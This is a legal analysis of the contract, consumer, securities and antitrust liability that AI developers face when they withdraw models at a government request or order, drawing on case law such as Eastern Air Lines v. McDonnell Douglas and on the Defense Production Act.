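A developer that is excused from performing may still have to refund its customers. Under the Restatement's general rule, when a court excuses one side from performing, the other side can recover what it paid for the missing performance. A contract can change this. In *VFLA Eventco v. William Morris Endeavor* (2024), a California appeals court let musicians keep about $6 million in deposits for a festival that the pandemic had stopped, because of how their force majeure clauses allocated the loss. A developer whose terms make fees non-refundable would similarly argue that its contract lets it keep them.

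### Whether a request is enough

None of these rules mentions requests. Section 264 requires a duty "to comply", which a company that is free to refuse doesn't have. California's Civil Code doesn't help a developer either, because it excuses performance prevented by "operation of law", which doesn't include a phone call from an official.

Courts drew this distinction in pandemic cases. In *In re Cinemex USA Real Estate Holdings* (2021), a Florida bankruptcy court relieved a cinema chain of rent for the weeks when government orders kept it closed. The court made the chain pay rent for the later period, when the authorities allowed it to reopen at reduced capacity but it stayed closed. Staying closed may have been sensible, since few people were going to the cinema, but it was the company's own decision.

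The UK Supreme Court took a more flexible view in *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch* (2021), a case about insurance policies that paid out when a public authority had "imposed" restrictions. On 20 March 2020, the prime minister told pubs and restaurants to close that night. Regulations made this compulsory a day later. The court held that a clear, mandatory instruction could count as a restriction even before it had legal force, if people would reasonably understand that they had to obey. General advice, such as appeals to keep a distance from others, did not count.

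If a California arbitrator borrowed that test, it would matter a great deal whether the request sounded like an instruction, such as a demand to take down two models within 90 minutes because of a national security threat, or like advice, such as an invitation to "consider pausing access". But *Arch* is an English decision about insurance, and the arbitrator would not have to follow it. The nearest American support is *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), in which a federal appeals court accepted informal government pressure as an excuse for late aircraft deliveries, against the background of a wartime-style priorities statute.

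Force majeure clauses can fill the gap if they are worded the right way. OpenAI's clause covers conditions beyond its reasonable control, "including but not limited to governmental action". An official's request is arguably governmental action, but the customer would reply that OpenAI controlled the outcome because it could have refused. Anthropic's clause is harder to use because it mentions only "circumstances beyond its reasonable control". A clause that listed "government requests, whether or not legally binding" would remove most of the doubt.

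These rules can leave a developer that cooperates quickly with a weaker defence than one that refuses until an order arrives. If the developer takes the model down within the hour, officials have no reason to issue an order, and it may spend the next 19 days without the excuse an order would have provided. Customers may never sue in either case, but a lawyer advising the company would notice the difference.

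### DataCell v. Valitor

A dispute in Iceland shows what can happen when a company cuts off a customer amid political pressure but without an official order. DataCell, an Icelandic hosting company, collected card donations for WikiLeaks. In late 2010, WikiLeaks began publishing US diplomatic cables, American politicians urged companies to stop serving it, and Visa and Mastercard suspended payments to it. In July 2011, DataCell opened a new payment channel through Valitor, a card processor in Iceland. Valitor closed it within about a day.

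DataCell sued for breach of contract and won. In 2012, a Reykjavik court ordered Valitor to reopen the channel, and Iceland's Supreme Court upheld that ruling in April 2013, with a daily fine of ISK 800,000 if Valitor disobeyed. In 2019, the Reykjavik court awarded damages of about ISK 1.2 billion, then worth roughly $10 million, and most of it went to Sunshine Press Productions, a company linked to WikiLeaks. The Supreme Court's finding of breach carries more authority than the damages figure, which comes from a court of first instance.

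Government pressure played a limited part in the case. The public pressure came from American politicians and fell mainly on American companies, so it reached Valitor at most indirectly. Valitor had no government order to show the court and defended itself with its contract and the card networks' rules. The court did not have to decide whether a direct official request would have excused it. A developer that receives a call from a cabinet department has a stronger argument for being excused.

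The damages award reflected the donations that WikiLeaks lost, even though Valitor could have earned only modest commissions from DataCell in the period at issue. These losses resemble the lost profits that AI developers' standard terms exclude. The case gives some idea of what a developer could owe if it had agreed to drop that exclusion for an important customer, or if a court refused to enforce it.

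### Claims outside the contract

Consumers can sue over what a developer told them when they paid. California's consumer-protection laws prohibit misleading advertising, and customers cannot waive their rights under the main statute, the Consumers Legal Remedies Act. The strongest plaintiff would be someone who bought a subscription after officials demanded the model's removal but before it went offline. On 12 June, that period lasted about nine hours. A developer can nearly eliminate this claim by pausing new sales while it decides how to respond.

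The sums are too small to make individual suits attractive. If a model accounts for a fifth of the value of a $20 monthly plan, 19 days without it cost the subscriber about $2.50. Lawyers would want to combine thousands of these claims, but OpenAI's consumer terms require individual arbitration and prohibit class actions. Lawyers sometimes respond to such terms by filing thousands of arbitrations at once, which can cost a company more in fees than the claims are worth. OpenAI has prepared for this too. When 25 or more similar claims arrive through the same lawyers within 90 days, the arbitration provider groups them into batches of up to 50.

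European consumers have rights that no contract can remove. Under the EU's Digital Content Directive of 2019, a consumer can get a proportionate price reduction if a digital service falls short of what the trader promised and the trader doesn't fix it. If the trader changes the service in a way that causes more than minor harm to the consumer's use of it, the consumer can usually end the contract within 30 days at no cost. National law decides whether the consumer can also claim damages and whether events beyond the trader's control excuse the trader from paying them. A separate directive lets approved consumer organisations sue on behalf of large groups, which makes small claims worth pursuing. An American liability shield would not necessarily block these claims in a European court.

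Shareholders might sue if a withdrawal hurt the share price. Under the main US anti-fraud rule, they would have to show that the company knowingly or recklessly misled investors, not just that the price fell. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the part of that rule on misleading statements. A company that said nothing about a confidential request would therefore be safer than one that assured investors it knew of no government objections. The rules are stricter for the documents that accompany a new share listing, where investors don't have to prove intent. Anthropic had filed to list its shares shortly before the June withdrawal.

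Shareholders would have more trouble attacking the decision to comply. Courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, rarely second-guess directors who made an informed choice in good faith. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of others the company affects. They could defend either complying or refusing, so these rules don't help predict what they will do.

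Claims for physical injury are the least likely and the hardest to limit. Suppose a clinic uses a model to sort urgent messages from patients, the model goes offline at 10 pm, and a patient with chest pain gets no reply. The patient never agreed to the developer's terms, so the liability cap and exclusions in them would not bind him. He would still have to show that the developer owed him a duty of care and that the withdrawal caused his injury, even though the clinic could have arranged a backup. The law firm Steptoe concluded from the Fable 5 episode that firms should not let critical work depend on a single model, and a developer's lawyers would argue that the clinic should already have known this.

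The developer might also be able to pass the cost on to its business customer. OpenAI's business customers promise to cover outsiders' claims related to products they build on its models, so OpenAI could ask the clinic to pay. Anthropic's customers make a narrower promise, which covers their own inputs and misuse of the service. Neither promise helps the developer much if the injury is serious and the customer is too small to pay for it.

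People who grow attached to a model have weaker claims. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, enough users objected that the company restored it for paying subscribers within days. Some of them described the loss as if they had lost a friend. Because American courts seldom award damages for distress over a broken contract, and a business that lost only money usually can't sue for negligence, many people with real losses would have no claim.

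### A hypothetical $489 million withdrawal

Take a hypothetical developer with a run rate of $47 billion, meaning that it would earn this much in a year at its current pace. One model brings in 20% of its revenue, and the developer withdraws that model for 19 days. The fees at stake are:

$47 billion × 0.20 × 19/365 ≈ $489 million

This is what the developer would have earned from the model, which differs from what customers could claim. Many API customers pay for each query, so they pay nothing while the model is off and have no fees to recover. Suppose 70% of the model's revenue comes from customers who pay per query, 25% from prepaid subscriptions, and 5% from businesses that reserve capacity at a fixed monthly price with an uptime guarantee.

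This example also assumes that a substitute costs API customers 10% more, and that subscribers who keep an older model lose half the value of the newer one. The uptime guarantee pays a credit of half the monthly fee, but excludes outages caused by events beyond the developer's control, which include an order but not a request. All of these assumptions are guesses that a real developer could replace with its own figures.

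| Customers | Fees over 19 days | Possible claims after an order | Possible claims after a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| API, paying per query | $342 million | None | $34 million for substitutes |
| Subscribers | $122 million | $61 million in refunds | $61 million in refunds |
| Reserved capacity | $24 million | None | $20 million in credits |
| Total (rounded) | $489 million | $61 million | $115 million |

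On these assumptions, a request costs the developer up to $54 million more than an order would. The total of $115 million is less than one day of its revenue. If stricter terms exclude the cost of substitutes, as Anthropic's do, the total falls by $34 million. If the terms also rule out refunds except where the law requires them, and a quarter of subscribers are EU consumers entitled to a price reduction, refunds fall to about $15 million. With the credits, the total is then about $35 million.

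The liability caps do almost nothing to limit these claims. A business customer's cap is typically the total it paid the developer for all services over the past year. A customer that spends $100,000 a month has a cap of $1.2 million, while its fees for this model over 19 days come to about $12,500. The caps matter mainly for customers who joined recently or have very large losses.

The exclusion of consequential damages is worth far more to the developer. If customers lost $3 in profit for every dollar of fees at stake, their lost profits would come to about $1.5 billion, and the standard terms would block claims for nearly all of that. But if customers who account for 10% of the model's revenue had negotiated the exclusion away, they could claim about $147 million after a request, more than all other claims in the example combined. A general counsel with little time to estimate the exposure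 should therefore focus on the largest signed contracts.

The developer's own lost sales could also exceed the claims. If half of the API spending moved to its older models and the rest went to competitors, the developer would lose $171 million in revenue from those customers alone.

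## Antitrust risk when developers act together

The $115 million in that example is for one developer withdrawing one model by itself. That developer faces little antitrust risk, because section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on collusion, applies only to agreements. A separate rule against monopolisation covers companies acting alone, but a developer that switches off its own product mostly loses customers to its rivals. Developers that coordinate their withdrawals face a much larger risk, and a plaintiff who wins collects triple damages.

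### When separate withdrawals become an agreement

Suppose an official calls three developers on the same afternoon with the same evidence, and all three switch off their models by evening. The official's calls explain the timing, even if a customer suspects a deal. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that parallel conduct does not support a conspiracy claim if independent decisions would explain it just as well. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) likewise concludes that a company that decides for itself to halt AI development, even under public pressure, has made no agreement.

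The antitrust risk is greater if the official relays messages between developers. A developer may say that it will withdraw its model only if its competitors withdraw theirs, since its customers would otherwise move to them. If the official passes on that condition and the others accept it, a plaintiff can argue that the companies reached an agreement through an intermediary. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the Supreme Court inferred a conspiracy among film distributors from identical letters that a cinema operator had sent them. Each letter named all the recipients, and each distributor knew the plan would be profitable only if the others joined. Developers could answer that the Court relied partly on the distributors' prospect of higher profits, and that they had no such prospect themselves.

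Courts still draw this kind of inference. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a July ruling that revived claims against Atlantic City casino-hotels over their shared pricing software. The hotels allegedly knew that their competitors were also entering non-public data into it. A developer that learns a rival's withdrawal time from a government official has received the same sort of information, although an official is a very different intermediary from a software vendor.

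The safest course is to share evidence of the danger and keep plans private. For example, a developer might warn a competitor of a vulnerability, such as a prompt that makes a model write working exploits. If it added that its model would be offline from six o'clock until Monday, the competitor would know when to expect new customers. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* similarly treats threat indicators, vulnerabilities and incident reports as safer to share than release timing and deployment conditions. Amazon's report of the Fable 5 jailbreak to Anthropic was of the safer kind. The severity scale that Anthropic later began drafting with other companies would be riskier if a given score committed all of them to withdraw a model.

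### How a court would judge a joint withdrawal

American courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. They treat a few kinds of agreement, including price-fixing, dividing up markets and restricting output, as illegal per se, meaning illegal regardless of any justification.

A plaintiff would call a joint withdrawal an output restriction, because the companies agreed to stop supplying something customers wanted. If the court accepted that label, the plaintiff would have to prove the agreement and its own loss, but the developers could not defend themselves by showing how dangerous the models were. In *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis of plans to slow AI development, the law firm Holland & Knight doubts that any safety justification would save an agreement classified this way.

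Under the rule of reason, the plaintiff would first have to show substantial harm to competition in a particular market. It might show that the three developers supplied most of the advanced coding models on sale and that the remaining suppliers raised prices during the outage. The developers would then have to show a benefit to competition. Even if they did, the plaintiff could win by showing that something less restrictive would have worked, such as separate requests to each company or a filter for the dangerous queries. The developers' chances would be much better if the withdrawal lasted five days and repaired one documented flaw than if it were open-ended.

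It is unclear whether safety counts as a benefit to competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to dangerous structures. The Supreme Court called this a "frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks courts would be similarly reluctant to accept that competition is too dangerous for the AI industry, though he says the scale of the risk might lead them to treat closely monitored pauses more leniently.

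David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and are protected by the ancillary restraints doctrine, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. That doctrine permits restrictions that a legitimate joint project reasonably needs. His argument fits a short withdrawal during which the companies work together to repair a shared flaw, but it fits less well if they simply agree to stop without any joint project.

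A joint decision to cut off a customer raises a different claim, a group boycott. If Anthropic and two competitors had agreed to refuse service to the foreign telecoms company that Anthropic cut off from Mythos in spring 2026, the telecoms company could have sued all three. The Supreme Court said in *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986) that it had generally limited automatic illegality to boycotts in which powerful firms pressure suppliers or customers not to deal with a competitor. A court would therefore probably apply the rule of reason to the telecoms company's claim.

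### Government encouragement as a defence

Developers who act together may face antitrust liability even if the government asked them to. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies had bought up surplus petrol from independent refiners in the mid-1930s to stop it from pushing down prices, and they said that federal officials had encouraged them. The Supreme Court reinstated their criminal convictions. It said that officials who knew of the programme and "winked at" it could not confer immunity, because Congress had set a specific procedure for getting approval and the companies had not completed it.

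Developers who withdrew a dangerous model would be more sympathetic defendants than companies that propped up prices, and the Justice Department would be unlikely to prosecute them for doing what another department had asked. But customers and state attorneys general can bring their own cases, and there the developers could face the oil companies' main difficulty. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act now gives companies a formal way to get antitrust protection for emergency cooperation, and a court could again conclude that companies that skipped the procedure cannot rely on an official's encouragement instead.

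The right to petition the government gives developers some protection from antitrust liability. Under *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), competitors may lobby together for government action even if it would hurt their rivals. Three developers could therefore jointly ask the Commerce Department to order every similar model offline, and they would not be liable for the effects of the order. However, having requested the order might weaken their excuse for breaking contracts.

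This protection does not cover developers who jointly withdraw a model before the order arrives. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers in Washington, DC, collectively refused new court-appointed cases until the city raised their fees. They wanted legislation and got it, but the Supreme Court held that their boycott was illegal per se.

Under the doctrine of implied immunity, a court sets antitrust law aside when it clearly conflicts with another regulatory system. In *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007), the Supreme Court dismissed claims that investment banks had colluded in selling new shares, relying on the fact that securities regulators had the power to supervise that conduct and used it. No federal agency has comparable powers over deployed AI models, and an informal request by phone is not supervision. The House bill on AI shutdowns might support a claim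 of implied immunity if it became law, but developers that obeyed separate orders under it would have little need for immunity, because they would not have made an agreement with each other.

### What a losing defendant pays

A successful antitrust plaintiff recovers three times its proven loss, plus legal fees. Liability is joint and several, so the plaintiff can collect the whole sum from any one defendant. If three developers' joint withdrawal costs customers $100 million, the judgment is $300 million, and the smallest of the three may have to pay it all.

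If one of three developers sued together has to pay all the damages, it cannot make the other two contribute. The Supreme Court ruled in *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981) that federal antitrust law gives defendants no right to contribution. Courts also subtract settlements only after tripling the loss. If the loss is $100 million and the first two developers settle for $20 million and $30 million, the third still faces $250 million. Each developer therefore has a strong reason to settle early, even if the case against it is weak.

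A developer's standard terms protect it less against antitrust claims than against contract claims. Courts generally won't enforce a term that waives antitrust damages in advance, so customers might recover the cost of substitute models even if their contracts exclude it. Bans on class actions protect the developer better. In *American Express v. Italian Colors* (2013), the Supreme Court enforced one against merchants with antitrust claims, even though pursuing each claim individually would have cost more than it could recover. A ChatGPT subscriber who lost $2.50 could be in the same position.

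Losses from a withdrawal are easier to prove than losses from slower progress. Legal 500 reports that a federal judge recently dismissed consumers' claims that Google's search agreements had held back innovation, because they had no evidence that better search options would otherwise have existed. Customers of a withdrawn model, by contrast, could show that they had been using the product and what they paid to replace it.

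### Clearances and how long they take

Section 708 gives the strongest protection. It lets companies make a voluntary agreement with the government to deal with a threat to national defence. The government must first find that such a threat may exist, announce meetings in advance and put an official in charge of them. The attorney general, after consulting the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), must also find in writing that a less anticompetitive arrangement would not work. A company that keeps to the agreement has an affirmative defence to antitrust claims, including claims by customers.

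Setting up such an agreement takes months. President Trump delegated the necessary powers for the Covid-19 response on 27 March 2020, and the agreement on medical supplies took effect on 17 August. But agencies can set up agreements before a crisis. The Maritime Administration has standing agreements in which shipping companies commit vessels for military emergencies. AI developers could similarly agree in advance on what would trigger a joint withdrawal and who would declare it, and officials could then activate the plan in an emergency.

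A business review letter is easier to get but gives less protection. A company describes a plan to the Justice Department, which says whether it currently intends to sue. The department considers only proposed conduct, so developers cannot withdraw their models first and ask for clearance afterwards. The process commonly takes months. The letter does not bind private plaintiffs, although Mondaq notes that judges may find the agencies' views persuasive.

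In March 2020, the Justice Department and the FTC promised to answer questions about pandemic response projects within seven days of receiving all the information they needed. The department issued its first letter under this procedure to medical suppliers working with the federal government on 4 April, eleven days after the announcement. This was very fast for antitrust review, but far too slow for a deadline like the 90 minutes Anthropic got in June 2026.

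Developers can use the two agencies' 2014 statement on cybersecurity as a guide when they exchange details of a jailbreak, without filing an application. The statement said that properly designed sharing of technical threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and the 2015 Act later added a statutory exemption for such sharing. The statement does not cover an agreement to stop supplying models.

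| Route | Time needed | Who could still sue | Use for a joint withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 708 agreement | Nearly five months in 2020; almost none if already in place | Anyone, but the company has a defence | Yes, if the agreement provides for it |
| Business review letter | Commonly months | Customers, rivals and states | Only for a plan submitted beforehand |
| 2020 expedited review | Seven days from a complete request | Customers, rivals and states | Agencies would need to create an AI version |
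| 2014 cyber statement | None | Customers, rivals and states | Sharing evidence only |

Companies also lack general guidance on working with competitors. According to aicentral's *The "Safety" Cartel*, the agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. They began consulting on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one by July. Research joint ventures can limit their liability to actual damages by notifying the agencies under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, but the Act would not protect an agreement to stop selling existing services.

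### The 2026 argument over an exemption

The public debate has mostly been about joint slowdowns in building new models. By 2025, Anthropic had asked regulators for guidance on what safety coordination is allowed, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei called on companies to coordinate limits on the pace of AI progress and said that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. He asked officials to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that companies need not wait for an exemption, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

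Subscribers filed a proposed class action six days after the essay appeared, accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow development and so making paid subscriptions less valuable. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, explains that the plaintiffs rely largely on executives' public replies to Amodei and do not object to a company slowing down on its own. Public approval of a general idea is weak evidence of a binding agreement. Even so, the speed of the suit supports developers who say the legal risk is real, because it was filed before the companies had announced any joint timetable.

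Antitrust officials did not welcome the request for a waiver. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more open. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that he was considering updating the cybersecurity guidance to cover AI. He offered to meet any leading developer with a concern, but said that none had asked.

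The companies then seem to have sought much more than a waiver for conversations. On 7 October, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

Many antitrust specialists think the companies overstate the risk. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under President Biden, said legitimate safety collaboration needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. Miller also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes allow more coordination than the debate suggests. OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to discuss it. This is good evidence that companies can talk about safety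 under current law, but it does not show that they could agree to stop supplying a product.

Others fear that an exemption would protect a cartel. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to letting a few commercially aligned companies write the rules behind a waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. There is some precedent for this concern. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a standards meeting with their own voters to keep plastic conduit out of a safety code. They argued that plastic was a fire hazard, but they were also protecting their sales. AI companies could similarly choose a danger threshold that their own models pass and a newcomer's fails.

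In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published anonymous answers from a panel of antitrust experts. Nearly all opposed a special exemption from Congress, but many wanted agency guidance. One asked for "prompt (!)" business review letters, and another wished for more confidence in today's agencies. Felstead takes the legal risk more seriously than most of the officials do, but also rejects a general exemption and wants a narrow mechanism with strict conditions.

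The case for an antitrust exemption is weaker for withdrawals than for slowdowns. A developer may refuse to slow down alone because its competitors would keep going, and a promise from them to slow down too solves that problem. A developer can withdraw a dangerous model without such a promise, and officials can ask each company separately. An exemption would help mainly if a developer refused to withdraw its model until its rivals withdrew theirs, and officials could often overcome that refusal by ordering all of them to do so.

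Felstead points out that a law setting the same limits for all developers would remove most of the antitrust risk, because obeying a legal duty is not a conspiracy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei proposed legislation that would include limits on how fast AI systems improve themselves. In *United States*, a summary of AI safety rules from the same month, Tam notes that several bills in Congress would create ways to suspend dangerous systems, but none had become law.

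### European competition law

An American exemption would not bind European authorities, which can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. EU law also covers coordination short of a formal agreement. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) cites a senior European Commission official who said of pricing algorithms that concerted practices or an exchange of information can be enough.

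Government encouragement is a weak defence in Europe too. Irish beef processors agreed to pay some competitors to leave the industry after a task force set up by the agriculture minister recommended cutting capacity. In 2008, the EU's Court of Justice held that the object of such an agreement was to restrict competition, so the authorities did not have to prove its effects. Companies can escape liability if national law required their conduct and left them no choice. They can also defend an agreement whose benefits reach consumers, if it restricts competition no more than necessary and does not eliminate it. Three developers that withdrew their models together at Washington's request would have to rely on the second defence in Europe, since no European law had required them to act.

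## Checking which protections already apply

American law already protects some companies that cooperate with the government, so a developer should check those protections before asking Congress for a new one. The quickest first step is to find out which statute, if any, the officials are relying on. A few statutes bar customers' claims when a company obeys an order. If no such statute applies, the developer must rely on defences that courts developed for other situations, or on an official's assurance, which offers less protection than it appears to.

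### Section 707 of the Defense Production Act

The broadest protection is section 707 of the Defense Production Act, which shields companies from damages and penalties for any conduct "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance with a rule, regulation, or order" under the Act. The protection holds even if a court later declares the order invalid, so a company can comply first and challenge the order afterwards. Section 707 requires no preparation by the company, unlike section 708, which protects joint action under government-approved agreements.

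Section 707 of the Defense Production Act was still law when U.S. Code's *Liability for compliance with invalid regulations* was last checked for updates, on 6 July 2026. Congress has exempted it from the expiry date that applies to most of the Act, but the powers to issue orders lapse unless Congress renews them. In October 2026 President Trump invoked the Act to spend $150 million on fuel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*, but he used a spending power, so this doesn't show that the ordering powers were in force. A lawyer relying on section 707 should confirm that they were in force on the day of the order. If they had lapsed, a court might decide that nobody could have issued an order under the Act.

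It is doubtful whether officials could use the Defense Production Act to withdraw a model. The Act lets the president put defence contracts ahead of other work and allocate materials, services and facilities. Commerce Department rules provide for directives that tell a company to stop producing something, so an order to stop serving a model is conceivable. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, complains that presidents of both parties have used the Act under an "ever-expanding definition of national defense". But before officials can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president has to find that it is scarce and essential to defence. The scarcity finding would be hard to make if officials' concern is that a dangerous model is too widely available.

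Section 707 would fit much better if the government wanted the model for itself. Suppose the Defense Department placed a priority order for so much of Mythos 5's computing capacity that Anthropic had to cut off its commercial customers. If those customers sued, they would be suing over Anthropic's compliance with an order under the Act, which is the situation Congress had in mind.

Lawyers disagree about which claims section 707 covers. *Defending the Producers*, an International Association of Defense Counsel article, argues that the section should protect manufacturers from product liability suits over goods the government compels them to make, but acknowledges that others read it more narrowly. This dispute matters less for withdrawals, where the main claims are for breach of contract.

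Section 707 also doesn't require the government to cover a company's costs. The companies that made Agent Orange, a herbicide that US forces sprayed in Vietnam, settled with veterans and then asked the government to reimburse them. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court refused, reasoning that the section gives companies immunity from liability but no right to reimbursement. A developer that settles early to avoid bad publicity would have to bear the cost of the settlement.

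### Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas

A request may count as an order under section 707. The main authority is *Eastern Air Lines, Inc. v. McDonnell Douglas Corporation* (1976), a Fifth Circuit ruling on late aircraft deliveries.

In 1965 Eastern began ordering jets from Douglas Aircraft to replace its propeller planes. It eventually signed for nearly 100, at a cost of about half a billion dollars. Ninety arrived late, by an average of about 80 days. Douglas ran so short of cash that its creditors pushed it into a merger with McDonnell. Eastern sued the merged company, McDonnell Douglas, in July 1970, and the company blamed the delays on the Vietnam War.

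Since the Korean War, airliners and military aircraft had carried the same priority rating. If a civilian order held up a military one, the Defense Department could apply for a higher rating, but getting it took weeks. By the end of 1965, there were too many urgent military orders for this to work, so the department asked for airliners to lose their rating altogether. The industry objected. As a compromise, airliners kept the rating and manufacturers agreed to put particular military orders first when the department asked. The official in charge of priorities endorsed the arrangement in a July 1966 letter, calling it a "voluntary agreement".

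Compliance wasn't very voluntary. Officials told companies they would get a formal directive if they resisted a request. An executive at Pratt & Whitney, which made all of Douglas's engines, testified that the company went along to stop the government from removing the rating on its commercial orders. The president of Menasco, which made landing gear, testified that Douglas was his company's most important customer and that Menasco had put military orders first against its own economic interest.

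The trial judge ruled that only formal written orders could excuse a delay, and excluded or struck the testimony about informal pressure, so the jury could not consider it. After a four-and-a-half-month trial, the jury found that none of the 7,426 days of delay was excusable. It awarded Eastern $22.2 million, most of it for lost profits, and the judge added $2.3 million in interest.

The Fifth Circuit reversed the judgment and ordered a new trial. It gave two separate reasons for excusing delays that the informal policy had caused. The contracts excused delays due to "any act of government", and the court refused to limit that phrase to formal acts. It also held that the requests were orders under section 707. Congress had not specified what form an order must take, and courts in both world wars had accepted oral instructions and polite requests if the government had the power to compel and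 the company knew it.

The court also worried that if section 707 covered only formal orders, suppliers would insist on correct paperwork while the military waited. It quoted a 1921 decision by New York's highest court: "The laggard who feared the financial results under his civilian contracts merits no encouragement." The modern argument for shielding AI developers that comply with requests is similar.

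Six years after the suit began, McDonnell Douglas had a good defence but still faced another trial. Eastern maintained that bad management had caused the delays, so a new jury would have to decide how much of the lateness was due to the military. The two companies also disputed whether Eastern had told McDonnell Douglas in time that it considered the contracts broken.

### How far the ruling reaches outside the Act

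The part of the ruling on section 707 doesn't help a developer if officials are relying on another statute. The demand to withdraw Fable 5 came with a threat of export controls. If Anthropic had agreed that afternoon, section 707 would not have applied, however strong the pressure.

The reasoning about contracts applies more broadly, because the court drew it from general contract law and asked whether the coercion was real. One of its examples was the *Kronprinzessin Cecilie*, a German liner that turned back to the United States just before the First World War began. In 1917 the Supreme Court excused the owner for abandoning the voyage, even though war had not yet been declared when the ship turned back. By the same logic, a developer that had switched off its model at 2:30 pm on 12 June 2026, about three hours before the order came, could say that it had anticipated a real order.

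That argument is easiest to make if the government issues the order. If the developer's cooperation makes an order unnecessary, the developer has to prove that officials would have issued one. In Eastern's case, the manufacturer had testimony from several suppliers and government letters describing the policy. A developer that received one phone call might have only its employees' notes as evidence.

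The officials in the 1960s also had clear authority. They could have issued a directive or removed the airliners' rating at any time, and the court thought resistance would have been futile. The Commerce Department's power to restrict Fable 5 was much less certain. The court accepted that a company can still be excused for following an invalid order if it believed in good faith that the order was valid. But the court relied on a comment to the Uniform Commercial Code that treats general acceptance by the trade as the best evidence of good faith, and the whole aviation industry had accepted the military's requests. AI developers have no such settled practice. In June 2026 Anthropic refused one request and OpenAI granted another under protest.

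A developer's protection depends partly on how its contract is worded. The Fifth Circuit read general phrases about events beyond a company's control as covering only unforeseen events, unless trade custom or the circumstances indicated otherwise. If the clause specifically named an event, though, it excused the company even if the event was foreseeable. Since the Fable 5 withdrawal, any large developer would struggle to call a government demand unforeseeable. OpenAI's force majeure clause names "governmental action", so it would probably still cover such a demand. Anthropic's general wording might not, at least for contracts it signed after June 2026.

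California law governed the aircraft contracts, as it does OpenAI's American contracts, so the decision is more relevant. But it doesn't bind California's courts, which might be slower to extend a case about aircraft and a war to online services. A developer has a reasonable argument if the official who holds a power threatens to use it by a stated deadline. If an official merely expresses concern and asks the developer to think about it, the developer should assume that *Eastern* won't help.

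### Obeying an export-control directive

US export rules rest on two federal statutes that give very different protection to companies that comply. The main one, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, punishes violations but has no clause protecting companies from customers' claims. A developer that obeys a directive under it has only the ordinary contract-law excuse for complying with a government order.

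The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the statute behind most US sanctions, gives companies far broader protection. Compliance with a regulation, instruction or direction under it counts as a "full acquittance and discharge for all purposes" of the company's obligation. The Act also shields a company from liability for anything it does or fails to do in good faith in reliance on such a direction. This is close to the immunity a developer would want from Congress.

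The June directive could arguably have rested on either the emergency statute or the 2018 law, because the section of the export rules it cited lists both among its sources of authority. A customer would argue that the 2018 law replaced the emergency statute as the real basis for export controls, while Anthropic would respond that the section still lists the emergency statute. Legion's lawsuit raised both statutes and might have produced some guidance, but Legion dropped it before the court ruled.

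The difference would matter most for the American customers that Anthropic cut off without being required to. The "acquittance" covers only compliance with the direction, so it might not cover cutting them off, though the broader protection for good-faith reliance might.

The emergency statute might cover some informal requests, because "instruction" and "direction" are looser terms than "order". The official would still need authority under the statute, which depends on a declared national emergency involving a foreign threat. A developer that receives a request should therefore ask which statute the official is acting under and get the answer in writing, because its position is considerably stronger if the official cites the emergency statute.

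### Government contractors and anti-terrorism products

The government contractor defence protects companies that build what the government specified. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the family of a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned after a crash sued the manufacturer, claiming that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the water pressure. The Supreme Court held that state law cannot make a contractor liable for a design defect in military equipment if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government didn't.

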